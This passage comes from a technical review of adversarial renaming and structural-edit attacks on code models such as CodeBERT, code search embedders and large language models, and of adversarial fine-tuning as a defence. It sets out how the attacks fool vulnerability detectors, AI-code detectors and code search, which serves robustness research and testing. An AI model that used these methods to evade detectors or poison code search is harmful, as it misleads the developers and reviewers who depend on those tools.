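where zᵢ is 1 if the attack edits site i and 0 if it doesn't, and uᵢ is a one-hot vector for the new token there. The attack may edit at most k sites. Since gradients need continuous values, the method first lets z and u take any value between 0 and 1. It then uses projected gradient descent: it takes a step towards a wrong answer and moves the result to the nearest point that respects the limits.

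Suppose k is 1 and a step gives z = (0.9, 0.7, −0.1). The nearest allowed point is (0.6, 0.4, 0). At the end, the method treats such values as probabilities and draws an edit from them. If it draws each site independently, it has a 24% chance of selecting both the first and second sites, which would break the limit, so it also needs to check the draw.

Srikant and colleagues found that updating z and u together could trap the search at a poor solution. Updating them in turn takes twice as much computation per round but converged faster in their experiments. Their best attack had about 1.5 times the success rate of an earlier gradient attack that chose its sites at random. This fits MOAA's ablation, in which choosing identifiers by importance also helped.

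Some of the edits are less safe than the paper assumes. An inserted `print` statement changes the program's output, and renaming an object's field is safe only if its definition and every use change too.

### What sub-tokens change

CodeBERT's tokenizer splits `index2dict` into three sub-tokens, so four occurrences of the name fill 12 input positions, each with its own gradient. A gradient-based attack has to combine these gradients because every occurrence must get the same new name.

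The new sub-tokens must also form a legal name. A gradient step usually ends at a point between sub-token embeddings, and the nearest sub-token may be a bracket or an operator. Even legal sub-tokens can combine into an illegal name, as `re` and `turn` form the Python keyword `return`. The tokenizer may split the finished name differently. If an attack chooses `in` and `dex`, the tokenizer may keep `index` whole, giving the model an input that the attack never evaluated. An attack that replaces sub-tokens one for one can't turn a name of three sub-tokens into a name of one, such as `map`.

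A further problem affects code2vec as well. The gradient describes the loss close to the current vector, but a new name may be far away. Suppose that the loss at a fraction t of the distance from the old vector to the new one is

0.3 + 0.5t − 0.7t²

At t = 0 the slope is 0.5, so the gradient predicts that the full change will raise the loss by 0.5, but the loss falls by 0.2. An image attack could stop at t = 0.1 and raise the loss by 0.043, but a renaming has to make the full change. DAMP deals with this by running the model on each new name.

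### Was ALERT right to rule DAMP out?

The gradient that DAMP needs exists for each of CodeBERT's sub-tokens, because CodeBERT looks them up in a table of vectors, and looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector. Yang and colleagues argue instead that DAMP requires one-hot input and therefore doesn't apply to CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, which use sub-tokens. They are right that the version for code2vec, which picks whole names from a vocabulary, won't work unchanged.

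Yefet and colleagues had already attacked models without a vocabulary of whole names. GGNN and GNN-FiLM build names from characters, so DAMP took gradients over characters instead. DAMP can therefore adapt to smaller units, but in one example it renamed `destination` to `scsqbhj`, which supports another of Yang and colleagues' objections, that gradient steps may produce unnatural names.

A later attack deals with sub-tokens directly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, attack models that match a written query to code by comparing their embeddings. The attack renames identifiers in unrelated code to make it look relevant. For each piece of a name, it estimates the effect of a replacement as

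influence = (e_new − e_old) · Σ gᵢ

where the sum covers every position at which that piece occurs in the identifier. The attack considers only sub-tokens that can appear in a name, gives different identifiers different names, and parses the result again. After each of five rounds it computes new gradients, and at the end it keeps the best version.

The method adds up the estimated effects of all the replacements, so it treats those within a round as independent. Evolutionary search doesn't need this assumption because it tests combinations on the model. Wang and colleagues found that average similarity stopped improving after about three rounds if they used the latest version from each round instead of the best so far. Some steps therefore made the result worse, as expected with an imperfect estimate.

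They also adapted DAMP and ran it on OASIS, a 1.5-billion-parameter code search model that uses sub-tokens. The attack increased the similarity for 978 of 1,000 query-code pairs. This is good evidence that Yang and colleagues' technical objection was too broad, although OASIS is a search model, not one of their classifiers.

The objection about naturalness is only partly answered. For the query "fastest way to load data", one version of the attack renamed the function `write_fits` to `preloadfastrab`, and another renamed it to `load_fast`. Wang and colleagues require new names to keep at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old ones. This rule controls only the form of a name, so `load_fast` looks normal but misdescribes a function that writes a file.

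### Access, cost and results

Yang and colleagues call white-box attacks less practical because outsiders can seldom get a model's weights. However, a developer testing their own model has access to the weights. Evolutionary search needs only confidence scores, and HogVul's location step also needs only these scores.

When the model's weights are available, calculating a gradient takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model. A gradient step does both, so it takes about as much computation as three queries. In a function with six variables and 40 substitutes for each, testing every rename separately takes 240 queries, while one gradient step estimates the effect of all 240. An attack that took five such steps and tested the ten best candidates each time would use about as much computation as 65 queries, compared with 930 queries for a full MIST run. Wang and colleagues' attack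 took about three seconds per example on one graphics card when it used CodeT5+, a small successor to CodeT5.

Gradient-based attacks need less computation, but that doesn't show they succeed more often. DAMP's published success rates are for code2vec and the two graph networks, while ALERT's and MOAA's are for CodeBERT and similar models. Wang and colleagues compare their attack with DAMP and the query-based CodeAttack, neither of which is evolutionary. A useful test would run both kinds of search on the same victim model, with the same substitute names and the same amount of computation. The gradient-based search would probably succeed sooner on easy cases, while a genetic algorithm might do better where several renames work only in combination.

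Naturalness seems to depend mainly on which names an attack can choose from, so a gradient attack could take CodeT5's suggestions for a variable and use the gradient only to rank them.

Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage in variety. A gradient attack typically follows one path and returns one program. Srikant and colleagues' method could produce a range of results by running once for each limit k, but NSGA-II produces a set of trade-offs in a single run. Evolutionary search can also use any edit that a tool can apply. Yefet and colleagues left out edits such as swapping statements because they are not differentiable. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop is not differentiable either.

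#### Evidence from images

In experiments on images, *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (2023) compared differential evolution with BMI-FGSM. Differential evolution builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones, while BMI-FGSM is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries. Bartlett and colleagues report in their follow-up that the evolutionary attacks were considerably faster on 50 images and changed far fewer pixels.

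The follow-up used 150 images and five classifiers. A single-objective search was fastest, and a version with NSGA-II's selection changed the fewest pixels.

These results suggest that an attacker without the weights may do better not to estimate a gradient. They provide little evidence about an attacker who can calculate the real one. They are also weak evidence about code, because differences between names aren't meaningful in the way that differences between pixel values are.

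### Gradients from a surrogate model

An attacker who can't inspect the victim model can instead attack a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available, and then send the resulting example to the victim. The attack transfers if the example also fools the victim. The surrogate can be a public model or a copy the attacker trains on the victim's outputs.

Early results on transfer were mixed. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples transferred between models trained on the same data, such as GNN-FiLM and GGNN. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021), which introduced the renaming attack ACCENT, generated examples on each of five comment-writing models and tested them on the other four. ACCENT's examples lowered comment quality more than examples from a baseline that, like MHM, used Metropolis–Hastings sampling.

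#### Transfer in code search

Wang and colleagues found much more consistent transfer. They generated examples on CodeT5+ and OASIS and tested them on other search models, including the closed model Voyage-code-3. Similarity to the query rose for between 93.6% and 99.0% of examples, depending on the pair of models and the dataset. A rise in similarity is a weaker result than a wrong answer, though, because the right code may still rank first.

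The paper's main result is that the attack lowered mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the right code always comes first, by up to 77 points. For Voyage-code-3, it fell from 87.06 to 9.52. In that test, each query had its own pool of code, and the attack had altered 10% of the irrelevant snippets to match that query.

A more realistic test used one shared collection of about 500 snippets, with one altered snippet aimed at each of 20 queries. The score fell by 11.9 points for OASIS and 14.4 for Nomic-embed-code, a model with 7 billion parameters. The right code usually stayed in the top five.

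The examples also misled large language models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to find the function that matched a description, and two of the wrong candidates had altered names. The table shows the results when Wang and colleagues removed parts of the attack. The similarity gains are increases in cosine similarity multiplied by 100, and the last column gives the average fall in accuracy across both language models and five programming languages.

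| Version of the attack | Similarity gain, CodeT5+ (surrogate) | Similarity gain, Nomic-embed-code | Fall in language models' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.86 | 39.25 | 17.3 |
| No gradient | 30.91 | 35.35 | 10.9 |
| No preference for words like those in the query | 30.93 | 22.68 | 7.3 |
| No style rule | 39.48 | 39.95 | 3.9 |

On Nomic-embed-code, the attack kept 90% of its effect without any gradient. Much of the transfer therefore comes from putting query words into the code, which has no direct equivalent in defect detection. Removing the style rule barely changed the attack's effect on the search models but nearly eliminated it on the language models, so natural names may make an attack more effective as well as harder for people to notice.

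Transferred attacks also need fewer queries. Against Voyage-code-3, CodeAttack made 10.8 million queries for 1,000 pairs and raised similarity by 5.18 points on average. The transferred attack made one query per pair and raised it by 28.03 points. An evolutionary attack could also save queries by running its whole search on the surrogate and sending only its best candidates to the victim.

#### Transfer to large code models

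Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, use a surrogate model without calculating gradients. Their attack, HABITAT, inserts dead code, comments and similar additions where masking the code changes the surrogate's embedding most. A bandit algorithm chooses among six kinds of insertion, trying each and gradually favouring those that have worked best. They tested the modified code on three large code models and report success rates of up to 64%.

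That figure comes from one combination. With UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model, as the surrogate on defect detection, the success rate was 64.56% against CodeLlama-7B but only 3.16% against StarCoder and 15.82% against StarCoder2-3B.

The large models also had a different task from the surrogate. Li and Tang showed them the original and altered programs and asked whether the two were functionally equivalent, so a "no" counted as a successful attack. The 64.56% matches 102 of 158 programs. HABITAT had fooled UniXcoder on only about a fifth of the same set, so most of CodeLlama's errors can't be on programs where the attack had already succeeded against UniXcoder. CodeLlama may just be bad at judging equivalence. Testing it on pairs where the altered program has only harmless random insertions would help show how many of its errors the attack caused.

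In the Python experiments, one of the six insertions is `print("")`, which outputs an empty line, so a model that classifies the programs with and without it as different is correct.

#### Transfer from a Pareto front

The abstract of *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* describes MOAA's examples as having "promising transferability", and the survey by Chen and colleagues also calls them transferable. Neither description includes how often the examples fool a second model.

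MOAA's transfer rate, like its success rate, depends on whether researchers count examples or programs. Suppose MOAA produces 30 examples for a program and each has an independent 5% chance of fooling another model. The transfer rate is 5% per example, but the chance that at least one of the 30 works is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The real gain from having 30 examples would be smaller, because candidates from the same population resemble one another and so their chances aren't independent.

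## Whether cheaper query-based searches do as well

ALERT's genetic stage and MOAA both maintain a population of candidates, and most of the queries in a run go to candidates that fail. Several other attacks also use only the victim model's outputs but select their queries more carefully, and their papers usually report more successes than ALERT with fewer queries. These comparisons seldom isolate the effect of the search, because the other attacks often use different replacement names or code edits too. Nearly all the comparisons also let each method run to its own limit instead of giving every method the same number of queries.

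### How each rival chooses its next query

BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, starts with names in the kinds of statement where renaming worked best in an earlier experiment. That experiment limited attacks on CodeBERT to three names from one kind of statement. With MHM's random names, renaming in `for` statements fooled the clone detector on 26.1% of programs, compared with 11.3% for `return` statements. For summarization, changing the method's name and parameters succeeded on 88.8% of programs, and no other kind of statement exceeded 36%. Each rate covers only the programs that contain that kind of statement, so the rate for `for` statements may be higher because programs with loops are easier to fool.

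BeamAttack uses beam search within each group of statements, keeping the best few partial rewrites (two for clone detection, three for vulnerability detection, five for summarization) and trying to extend each one. A beam amounts to a small population without crossover or random mutation.

In the worked ALERT example, the greedy pass failed because it fixed `x` as the new name for `a` too early. A beam search of width two would keep both ⟨a:x⟩ and ⟨c:z⟩. It would then try every name for `a` with ⟨c:z⟩ and find ⟨a:w, c:z⟩, which fools the victim model. With three variables and 30 names each, the search takes at most 90 queries for the first step and 120 for the second.

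RNNS, by Zhang and colleagues, draws on a large collection of variable names from real code. It first gives each variable 16 fixed test names and measures how much the victim's output varies, then attacks the most sensitive variable first. An encoder E turns every name into a vector, and RNNS uses the direction of recent progress to guess where better names lie:

Δ′ = 0.8Δ + 0.2 × [E(current best) − E(previous best)]

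target = E(current best) + Δ′

Suppose the previous best name has the vector (0.2, 0.1), the current best has (0.4, 0.5), and Δ starts at zero. Then Δ′ is (0.04, 0.08) and the target is (0.44, 0.58). RNNS tests the 60 names nearest to the target, after removing any that differ too much from the original name in meaning or length. It repeats this up to six times per variable. Choosing the 60 names takes no queries, so the collection can be very large.

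CODA, from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, uses programs from the class that the victim ranks second as references. It samples 256 of them from the training data and keeps the 64 most similar to the target, ignoring names. It then generates 64 structural rewrites of the target and picks the one closest to these references. Neither selection requires queries. Finally, it renames identifiers one pair at a time, starting with the most similar names, and queries the victim only to check whether its answer has changed.

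This means the search needs few queries, but CODA also needs labelled programs that the victim model classifies correctly. Checking those programs takes queries too. Many targets can share these checks, and a per-target query count may leave them out.

*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) presents ITGen, which learns from failed attempts. It encodes each rewrite as a bit vector and uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far, predicts the scores of untested rewrites, and queries the code model with one whose predicted score is promising or very uncertain.

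Suppose each bit records whether a particular name has changed. If 1000 and 0010 both lower the victim's confidence, the statistical model may predict, before the attack queries the victim with 1010, that this combination will lower it further. A genetic algorithm would have to produce that combination by chance, and it keeps no record of the candidates it discards.

### Results against ALERT

The table gives success rates against CodeBERT, with average queries per program in brackets. All the methods ran to their own limits.

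| Rival | Task | Rival | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | Clone detection | 22.4% (1,993) | 14.5% (2,264) |
| | Summarization | 51.5% (372) | 48.6% (566) |
| RNNS | Clone detection | 46.5% (666) | 28.7% (2,155) |
| | Authorship attribution | 73.4% (1,030) | 35.0% (683) |
| CODA | Average of five tasks | 73.0% (79% fewer than ALERT) | 38.5% |

BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and used fewer queries in 15. It averaged 1,690 queries to ALERT's 1,920, only 12% fewer. Half of the combinations involved datasets that weren't used to choose the order of statements, so the order seems to generalise.

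BeamAttack's advantage over ALERT does not appear in later papers. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* found ALERT ahead of BeamAttack by 17.9% to 14.2% on clone detection and by 48.4% to 37.3% on summarization. Huang and colleagues report that ITGen improved on ALERT's success rate by 48% and on BeamAttack's by 70%, which suggests that BeamAttack was weaker than ALERT in their experiments too.

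ITGen's lead also shrank in the 2026 paper, where it succeeded on 20.7% of clone detection programs, a relative improvement of about 16% over ALERT, although it also made fewer queries.

RNNS beat ALERT on all 18 victims and needed fewer queries on 13. Its larger collection of names probably explains part of this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits on those names, success against CodeBERT on authorship attribution rose from 73.4% to 91.7%, and the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448. An attack with a looser standard of naturalness can therefore look like a more efficient search.

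CODA's comparison with ALERT has two weaknesses. First, CODA can restructure code, which ALERT cannot do. Second, six of the success rates given for ALERT match those in the original ALERT paper to the second decimal place, although the CODA paper describes its results as averages of ten runs. Those six figures may come from the older paper instead of new runs.

MOAA's query counts can't be added to this table because they cover only programs on which the attack succeeded. Suppose an attack fools the victim model on 20 of 100 programs after 100 queries each, and fails on the other 80 after 1,000 queries each. Its average is 100 queries by MOAA's count, but 820 by the count used here, which includes all 100 programs. The best direct evidence comparing NSGA-II with one of these rivals comes from the MIST study, where MOAA beat CODA by at least 20 points in all four comparisons and made fewer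 queries.

### Holding the names fixed

Zhang and colleagues also compared RNNS with a population-based search, a particle swarm attack designed for ordinary text. They gave the attack RNNS's search space and ran both methods against CodeBERT on three tasks.

| Task | RNNS | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.2% (588) | 63.6% (3,945) |
| Authorship attribution | 73.4% (1,030) | 52.3% (4,350) |
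| Classifying Java programs by problem | 75.1% (816) | 47.3% (5,076) |

The swarm used four to seven times as many queries and succeeded less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combinatorial search is inefficient when each variable has many possible names. This is good evidence against that particular swarm, which was not designed for code. A swarm or genetic algorithm tuned for large name lists might do better. Another text attack, LSH, made about half as many queries as RNNS but succeeded 43 to 54 points less often, so a search that uses few queries can also stop far too early.

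Wen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about genetic search. When names were ranked by how little they change the vector for the whole program, a genetic algorithm was the best single search in seven of 12 task-model combinations. The best pairing overall ran RNNS first and then a genetic algorithm, and it beat ALERT by up to 22.57%. This suggests that population-based search is most useful as a second stage, after a search that needs less computation has found the easy cases.

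The value of genetic search also depends on whether programs or queries are in short supply. Suppose greedy search takes 200 queries per program and genetic search takes 1,200, roughly the ratio that Wen and colleagues found. At the average success rates they reported, 120,000 queries would let genetic search attack 100 programs and fool the victim model on 49, while greedy search could attack 600 and fool it on about 270. Greedy search would therefore be far better for collecting training examples from a large codebase, but someone measuring robustness on a fixed test set may want genetic search's four-percentage-point higher success rate.

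### Filtering candidates before the query

Some newer attacks avoid wasted queries by using the victim model's attention, roughly how much weight the model gives to each token. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) uses attention to find the parts of a program that matter most to the victim model.

Sun and colleagues built ADVSEL, an attention-based filter that works with existing attacks. They found that successful rewrites shift the model's attention more than failed ones do, and that the shift is already visible in the early layers. ADVSEL runs a candidate through the first few layers to estimate the size of the shift. Because a large shift may not push the model towards a wrong answer, ADVSEL then uses a small classifier to judge the shift's direction. It sends only promising candidates to the full model.

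They added ADVSEL to ALERT, RNNS and WIR-Random. Across five code models and four tasks, it cut queries by 35% to 43%, while success rates fell by less than 1%. When Sun and colleagues limited every attack to 300 queries, ADVSEL improved success rates for all the models and tasks, by 4.71% to 55.09% on average. This is one of the few comparisons with a fixed budget per program. (HogVul's test, by Yang, He and colleagues, fixed the total for a whole dataset.)

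The result is better evidence of wasted queries than of whether searching with a population helps. More than a third of the candidates these attacks would have tested were hardly worth testing, whether a genetic algorithm or a simpler search had proposed them. Filtering can also be combined with evolutionary search. For example, a genetic algorithm could produce 100 children and query only the 30 that pass the filter.

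The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in queries. If a filter runs every candidate through three of 12 layers and rejects 40%, the total is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 of the original computation, a saving of 15%. Sun and colleagues measured a drop of about 21% in running time. ADVSEL also needs attention weights from inside the victim model, so it is a gray-box attack and won't work on a remote model that returns only answers. The term "Code LLM" in the paper's title is broad, since the models studied include CodeBERT and CodeT5.

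### Structural edits with a greedy search

The September 2026 attack, Strike, uses no population. A language model first rewrites the program one block at a time, inserting lines that do nothing, replacing control structures and reordering independent statements. Strike tests three of these rewrites at a time, builds on the best and stops at the first success. After two batches without progress, it tests fewer at a time and eventually gives up on that kind of edit.

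If the structural edits fail, Strike starts renaming. At each step it tests every substitute for every remaining name and keeps the best. It continues after one rename that doesn't help, but stops after two in a row. This is a more thorough greedy search than ALERT's. With six names and 30 substitutes each, it can take

180 + 150 + 120 + 90 + 60 + 30 = 630 queries

whereas ALERT's greedy pass takes at most 180, plus those for its importance scores.

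The success rates below are averages across CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Each competing method used its default settings, and a dash means that its public code didn't support the task.

| Task | Strike | CODA | ITGen | BeamAttack | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.5% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| Vulnerability detection | 98.5% | 93.3% | – | – | 63.1% |
| Summarization | 73.5% | – | – | 37.3% | 48.4% |

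Strike's lead over the best rival was statistically significant in all nine combinations of task and model, but ITGen and CODA made fewer queries than Strike on clone detection, and ALERT made the fewest on vulnerability detection. Strike's average ranged from 155 queries for summarization with CodeBERT to 1,505 for vulnerability detection with the same model. These counts leave out Strike's requests to the language model that writes the edits, about four or five per program.

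In an ablation without structural edits, Strike's greedy renaming still succeeded 55% of the time on average across the tasks and models, compared with 43% for ALERT. So a search can beat ALERT without a population or structural edits. But the better results may come from the names rather than the search, since Strike takes its names from unrelated programs and ALERT uses a pre-trained model.

The near-perfect rate on vulnerability detection also calls for some caution. The paper names the Juliet test suite as its data, but the number of programs and CodeBERT's accuracy (63.76%) exactly match those for the FFmpeg and QEMU defect data that Zhang and colleagues used. Whichever dataset the paper used, the detectors were right less than two thirds of the time, and such uncertain predictions are easy to flip.

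### Large language models as victims

Each query costs more with a large model. Du and colleagues warn that attacks needing huge numbers of queries may become unaffordable as the strongest models become closed, paid services. At the GPT-4 price Mu and colleagues used for their $18 estimate, running ALERT on 1,000 test programs would cost about $18,000. Prices vary a great deal, but at any given price, a search that takes six times as many queries costs about six times as much.

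A hosted model may also return an answer without a usable confidence. An attacker could repeat the question and use the share of correct answers instead, but with 20 repeats and a true share near 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to two points takes 625 repeats for each candidate. A single rename often changes the confidence by only a few points, so a genetic algorithm or greedy search would mostly be choosing candidates by chance. If the model always gives the same answer to the same program, repeating the question adds no information.

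This problem affects CODA's renaming stage less, since that stage only checks whether the label has changed. When there are only two labels, CODA can also choose its reference programs without a confidence score.

Summaries cause a similar problem, because Strike scores them by their BLEU-4 overlap with a reference. If ten renames all produce the same summary, they get the same score, and the search can't rank them by how close they are to changing it. A query budget that is enough for classification may therefore be too small for summarization, or the reverse.

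Larger models are not necessarily harder to fool. The Strike paper also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which has about 12 times as many parameters as CodeBERT, fine-tuned for vulnerability detection. Strike succeeded on 99.96% of programs with an average of 806 queries, and CODA succeeded on 96.18% with an average of 1,549. This detector was only 62% accurate, so these results have the same weakness as the others.

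#### ALERT against rewrites by GPT-4

Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, used GPT-4, a large language model, to write the edits. They had it edit each of 4,072 solutions from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, in 28 ways, such as changing the style of names or replacing loops. They submitted the 114,016 results to the site's tests, and only 41.85% passed. After further checks that GPT-4 had made the requested change and no other, 35,498 remained. Attacks that let a language model edit code freely need to test that the edited code still works.

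On variable renaming, ALERT fooled five authorship models 72% of the time on average, and GPT-4 fooled them 21% of the time. ALERT got feedback from the victim model on many names, while GPT-4 had none. If GPT-4 made five independent attempts, each with a 21% chance, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller, but much of ALERT's advantage may come from having more attempts. The comparison shows that feedback and repeated attempts help, but it is weak evidence that a genetic algorithm is the best way to use them.

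The smaller models were more robust to GPT-4's rewrites. The last column covers only programs that all the models had attributed correctly. The ContraBERT models are versions of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with extra training on equivalent programs.

| Victim | Parameters | Rewrites that succeeded | Same, on shared programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 16.6% | 11.2% |
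| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.6% | – |

Dipongkor and colleagues found that the four smallest models relied on many kinds of token, while the larger ones relied on a few. A rewrite that changes one kind of token would therefore leave intact more of what the smaller models rely on. This is plausible, but size alone may not explain the pattern, because the models also differ in design and training, and the researchers could fine-tune only a small part of Code Llama.

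Robustness to these rewrites is also weak evidence of robustness to a search. ALERT fooled each of the five models it could attack, including all four of the smallest, at least 67% of the time. Dipongkor and colleagues couldn't run it on DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama because neither was trained to fill in hidden tokens, which is how ALERT generates substitute names. An adapted version could take its names from CodeBERT and use the larger model only for confidence scores. That would test whether the smaller models are still more robust when the attacker can search.

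### A fair test

A test of whether a population-based search is worth its queries should give every search the same victim model, programs, substitute names and permitted edits, so that the searches differ only in which candidate they test next. It should include random search, greedy search, beam search, Bayesian optimization, a single-objective genetic algorithm and NSGA-II. It could also include RNNS's rule, applied by choosing the nearest names from the shared list.

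The query budget should count every call to the victim model, including calls for importance scores, test names, reference programs and failed attacks. If a greedy search finishes early, it should restart with a different order of variables until it has used its budget. Otherwise, the genetic algorithm gets extra attempts.

If researchers record when each program first yields a success, one run shows the success rate at every budget. Here is an invented example:

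| Queries allowed per program | Greedy with restarts | Genetic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 12% |
| 300 | 44% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 48% | 56% |

In the full table, genetic search does worse than greedy search when both are limited to 300 queries. A paper that stopped greedy search at 300 queries and genetic search at 3,000 would report 44% for greedy search and 56% for genetic search, and readers might conclude that genetic search is better at any query limit.

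Each search needs several random seeds, perhaps ten, because one lucky starting population can change the result. More seeds don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of programs. With 1,000 programs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error from that choice is about 1.6 percentage points, so comparing the methods program by program is better than comparing their average success rates.

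Evaluating NSGA-II requires a second curve, because fooling the victim model is only one of its objectives. This curve would include only successes within limits fixed in advance, such as a name distance of at most 1 and at most 10% of tokens changed. The other searches would have to reject candidates outside the same limits. If NSGA-II leads on neither curve, a simpler search would do as well for anyone who needs one example per program. If it leads only on the second, its population helps to find natural examples but not to fool the model more often.

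## Using the examples to harden a model

Adversarial fine-tuning aims to teach the victim model to give the same answer whatever the variables are called. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Attack programs from the training set that the victim classifies correctly, skipping any with no name to change.
2. Keep one rewrite of each program: the first that changes the victim's answer or, if none does, the one that most lowers its confidence in the correct label.
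3. Give the rewrite the original program's label.
4. Mix the rewrites with original training programs.
5. Train the victim further on the mixture.
6. Test the new model on clean and attacked programs that were not in its training data.

Step 2 leaves most of an NSGA-II attack's output unused. Against the detector CodeGPTSensor, MIST needed fewer than 60 queries on average to find its first success, and 30 of those went to the starting population. Many of the training examples therefore come from the first round or two, before selection has done much to favour natural names and small edits.

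Step 3 is safe only if the rewrite behaves as the original does. If an edit adds a bug to a clean function, keeping the label "clean" trains a detector to miss that bug. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* tested Strike's rewrites on about 1,500 functions per victim model, and between 98.4% and 98.8% of them produced the same kind of result as the original when run. (The paper describes these as Juliet functions, so the doubt about its dataset applies here too.) A separate check of the code's structure passed 99.6% of renamings but only 92.6% of replaced loops and branches. Most of the rest were inconclusive, and leaving those out of the training data is an easy precaution.

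Step 4 keeps the model from losing its original skill. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the code search model CodeT5+ with and without ordinary training data. Its mean reciprocal rank on clean code was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 72.3 after fine-tuning with the ordinary data, and 34.1 after fine-tuning without it.

### ALERT's retraining experiment

In 2022, Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training sets of their six victim models and fine-tuned each model on the original programs plus up to one rewrite of each. They then tested the new models on the adversarial examples from their earlier attacks on the test sets, all of which the original models had misclassified. On average, the retrained CodeBERT models classified 87.59% of ALERT's examples correctly, and the retrained GraphCodeBERT models 92.32%.

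Zero is a misleading baseline, though. On a task with two labels, a model that guessed at random would get 50% of these examples right. Many of the examples lie close to the decision boundary, because ALERT's greedy pass stops as soon as the answer changes, so almost any further training might move some of them back to the right side. The experiment did not include a control that trained the victim for just as long on unmodified programs. The result for authorship attribution is more impressive, because the retrained CodeBERT got 87.36% right, while random guessing among 70 authors would succeed about 1% of the time.

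The models did less well on examples from MHM, even though MHM used ALERT's substitute names. CodeBERT got an average of 67.89% right and GraphCodeBERT 75.93%, though GraphCodeBERT got only 48.28% right on clone detection. Yang and colleagues do not report how accurate the retrained models were on clean code.

### CodeGPTSensor+

Yin and colleagues used MIST to harden CodeGPTSensor into CodeGPTSensor+. They attacked a random 10% of the training set, then fine-tuned the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial code.

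| Test set | Accuracy of CodeGPTSensor | Accuracy of CodeGPTSensor+ |
|---|---|---|
| Java, clean | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| Python, clean | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Java, modified by MIST | 0.325 | 0.944 |
| Python, modified by MIST | 0.260 | 0.969 |

The fine-tuning greatly improves detection on modified code without reducing accuracy on clean code. But the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that CodeGPTSensor+ labels about 13% of the human-written functions in the modified Java set as machine-written, up from about 4% before the fine-tuning. In Python, the same error fell from nearly all human-written functions to about 4%. The Java training examples probably taught the detector that code in a human style may still come from a language model, so it catches more machine-written functions but also mislabels more human-written ones.

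### Training on one attack, testing on another

A model might learn to resist only the attack that produced its training data. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* introduced a check for this that later studies copied. It splits the test set in two, generates training examples from one half with each attack, and tests every retrained model on each attack's successful examples from the other half. The table shows the average share of examples that the retrained models got right. CARROT is a renaming attack that uses the victim model's gradient.

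| Training examples from | Tested on CARROT | Tested on ALERT | Tested on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40% | 51.56% | 49.65% |
| ALERT | 46.57% | 58.94% | 58.15% |
| CODA | 62.19% | 65.67% | 73.95% |

Training on CODA's examples gave the best average against all three attacks, although it did worse than training on a rival's examples in five cases. The paper attributes those cases to the resemblance between training and test examples from the same attack. Training on ALERT's examples fixed only 59% of the errors ALERT caused here, compared with about 90% in the original experiment. The amount of data may explain the gap, since half of the defect test set is 1,366 functions and the full training set has 21,854.

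Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CodeGPTSensor and GPTSniffer with four attacks. Models usually did best against the attack that had produced their training examples. Models trained on examples from the single-objective attacks ALERT or CODA did worse on examples from MOAA and MIST. Training on MIST's examples worked well against all four attacks, and in Python it raised accuracy on MOAA's examples to 0.993 for GPTSniffer and 0.961 for CodeGPTSensor.

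Yin and colleagues see this as an advantage of multi-objective search, but the training sets also differed in how many examples fooled the detector. In Python, ALERT fooled CodeGPTSensor on only 6% of functions, so about 94% of its training examples were near misses that the detector already classified correctly. MIST succeeded on 60%. A model probably learns more from examples it misclassifies than from ones it already gets right. Training on the same number of successful examples from each attack would separate this effect from that of the search.

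The Strike paper repeated the cross-test in 2026. On vulnerability detection, models trained on Strike's examples got 68.6% of Strike's test examples right, compared with 55.4% after training on CODA's and 50.8% after training on ALERT's, which is what random guessing would achieve. Summarization was harder to repair. Strike's test examples had reduced the original models' BLEU-4 scores to zero. Training on examples from ALERT or BeamAttack raised the average to between 10 and 11, compared with nearly 20 on clean code.

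The training examples also may not need to come from a search. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) compared ALERT's examples with rewrites produced without querying the victim model. Models trained on either kind resisted attacks about equally well.

### Fixed and fresh attacks

All of these tests use fixed examples generated by attacking the model before it was retrained. Even when the test programs are new, the search rewrote them to exploit weaknesses in the old model.

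Suppose a detector fails when `buffer` is renamed to `queue`. After retraining, it answers correctly with `queue` but fails with `fifo`. A fixed test with only the `queue` version would count the defence as a success, but a new search would try other names, find that `fifo` lowers the model's confidence, and fool it again. Retraining on one rewrite per program leaves almost all other combinations of names untested.

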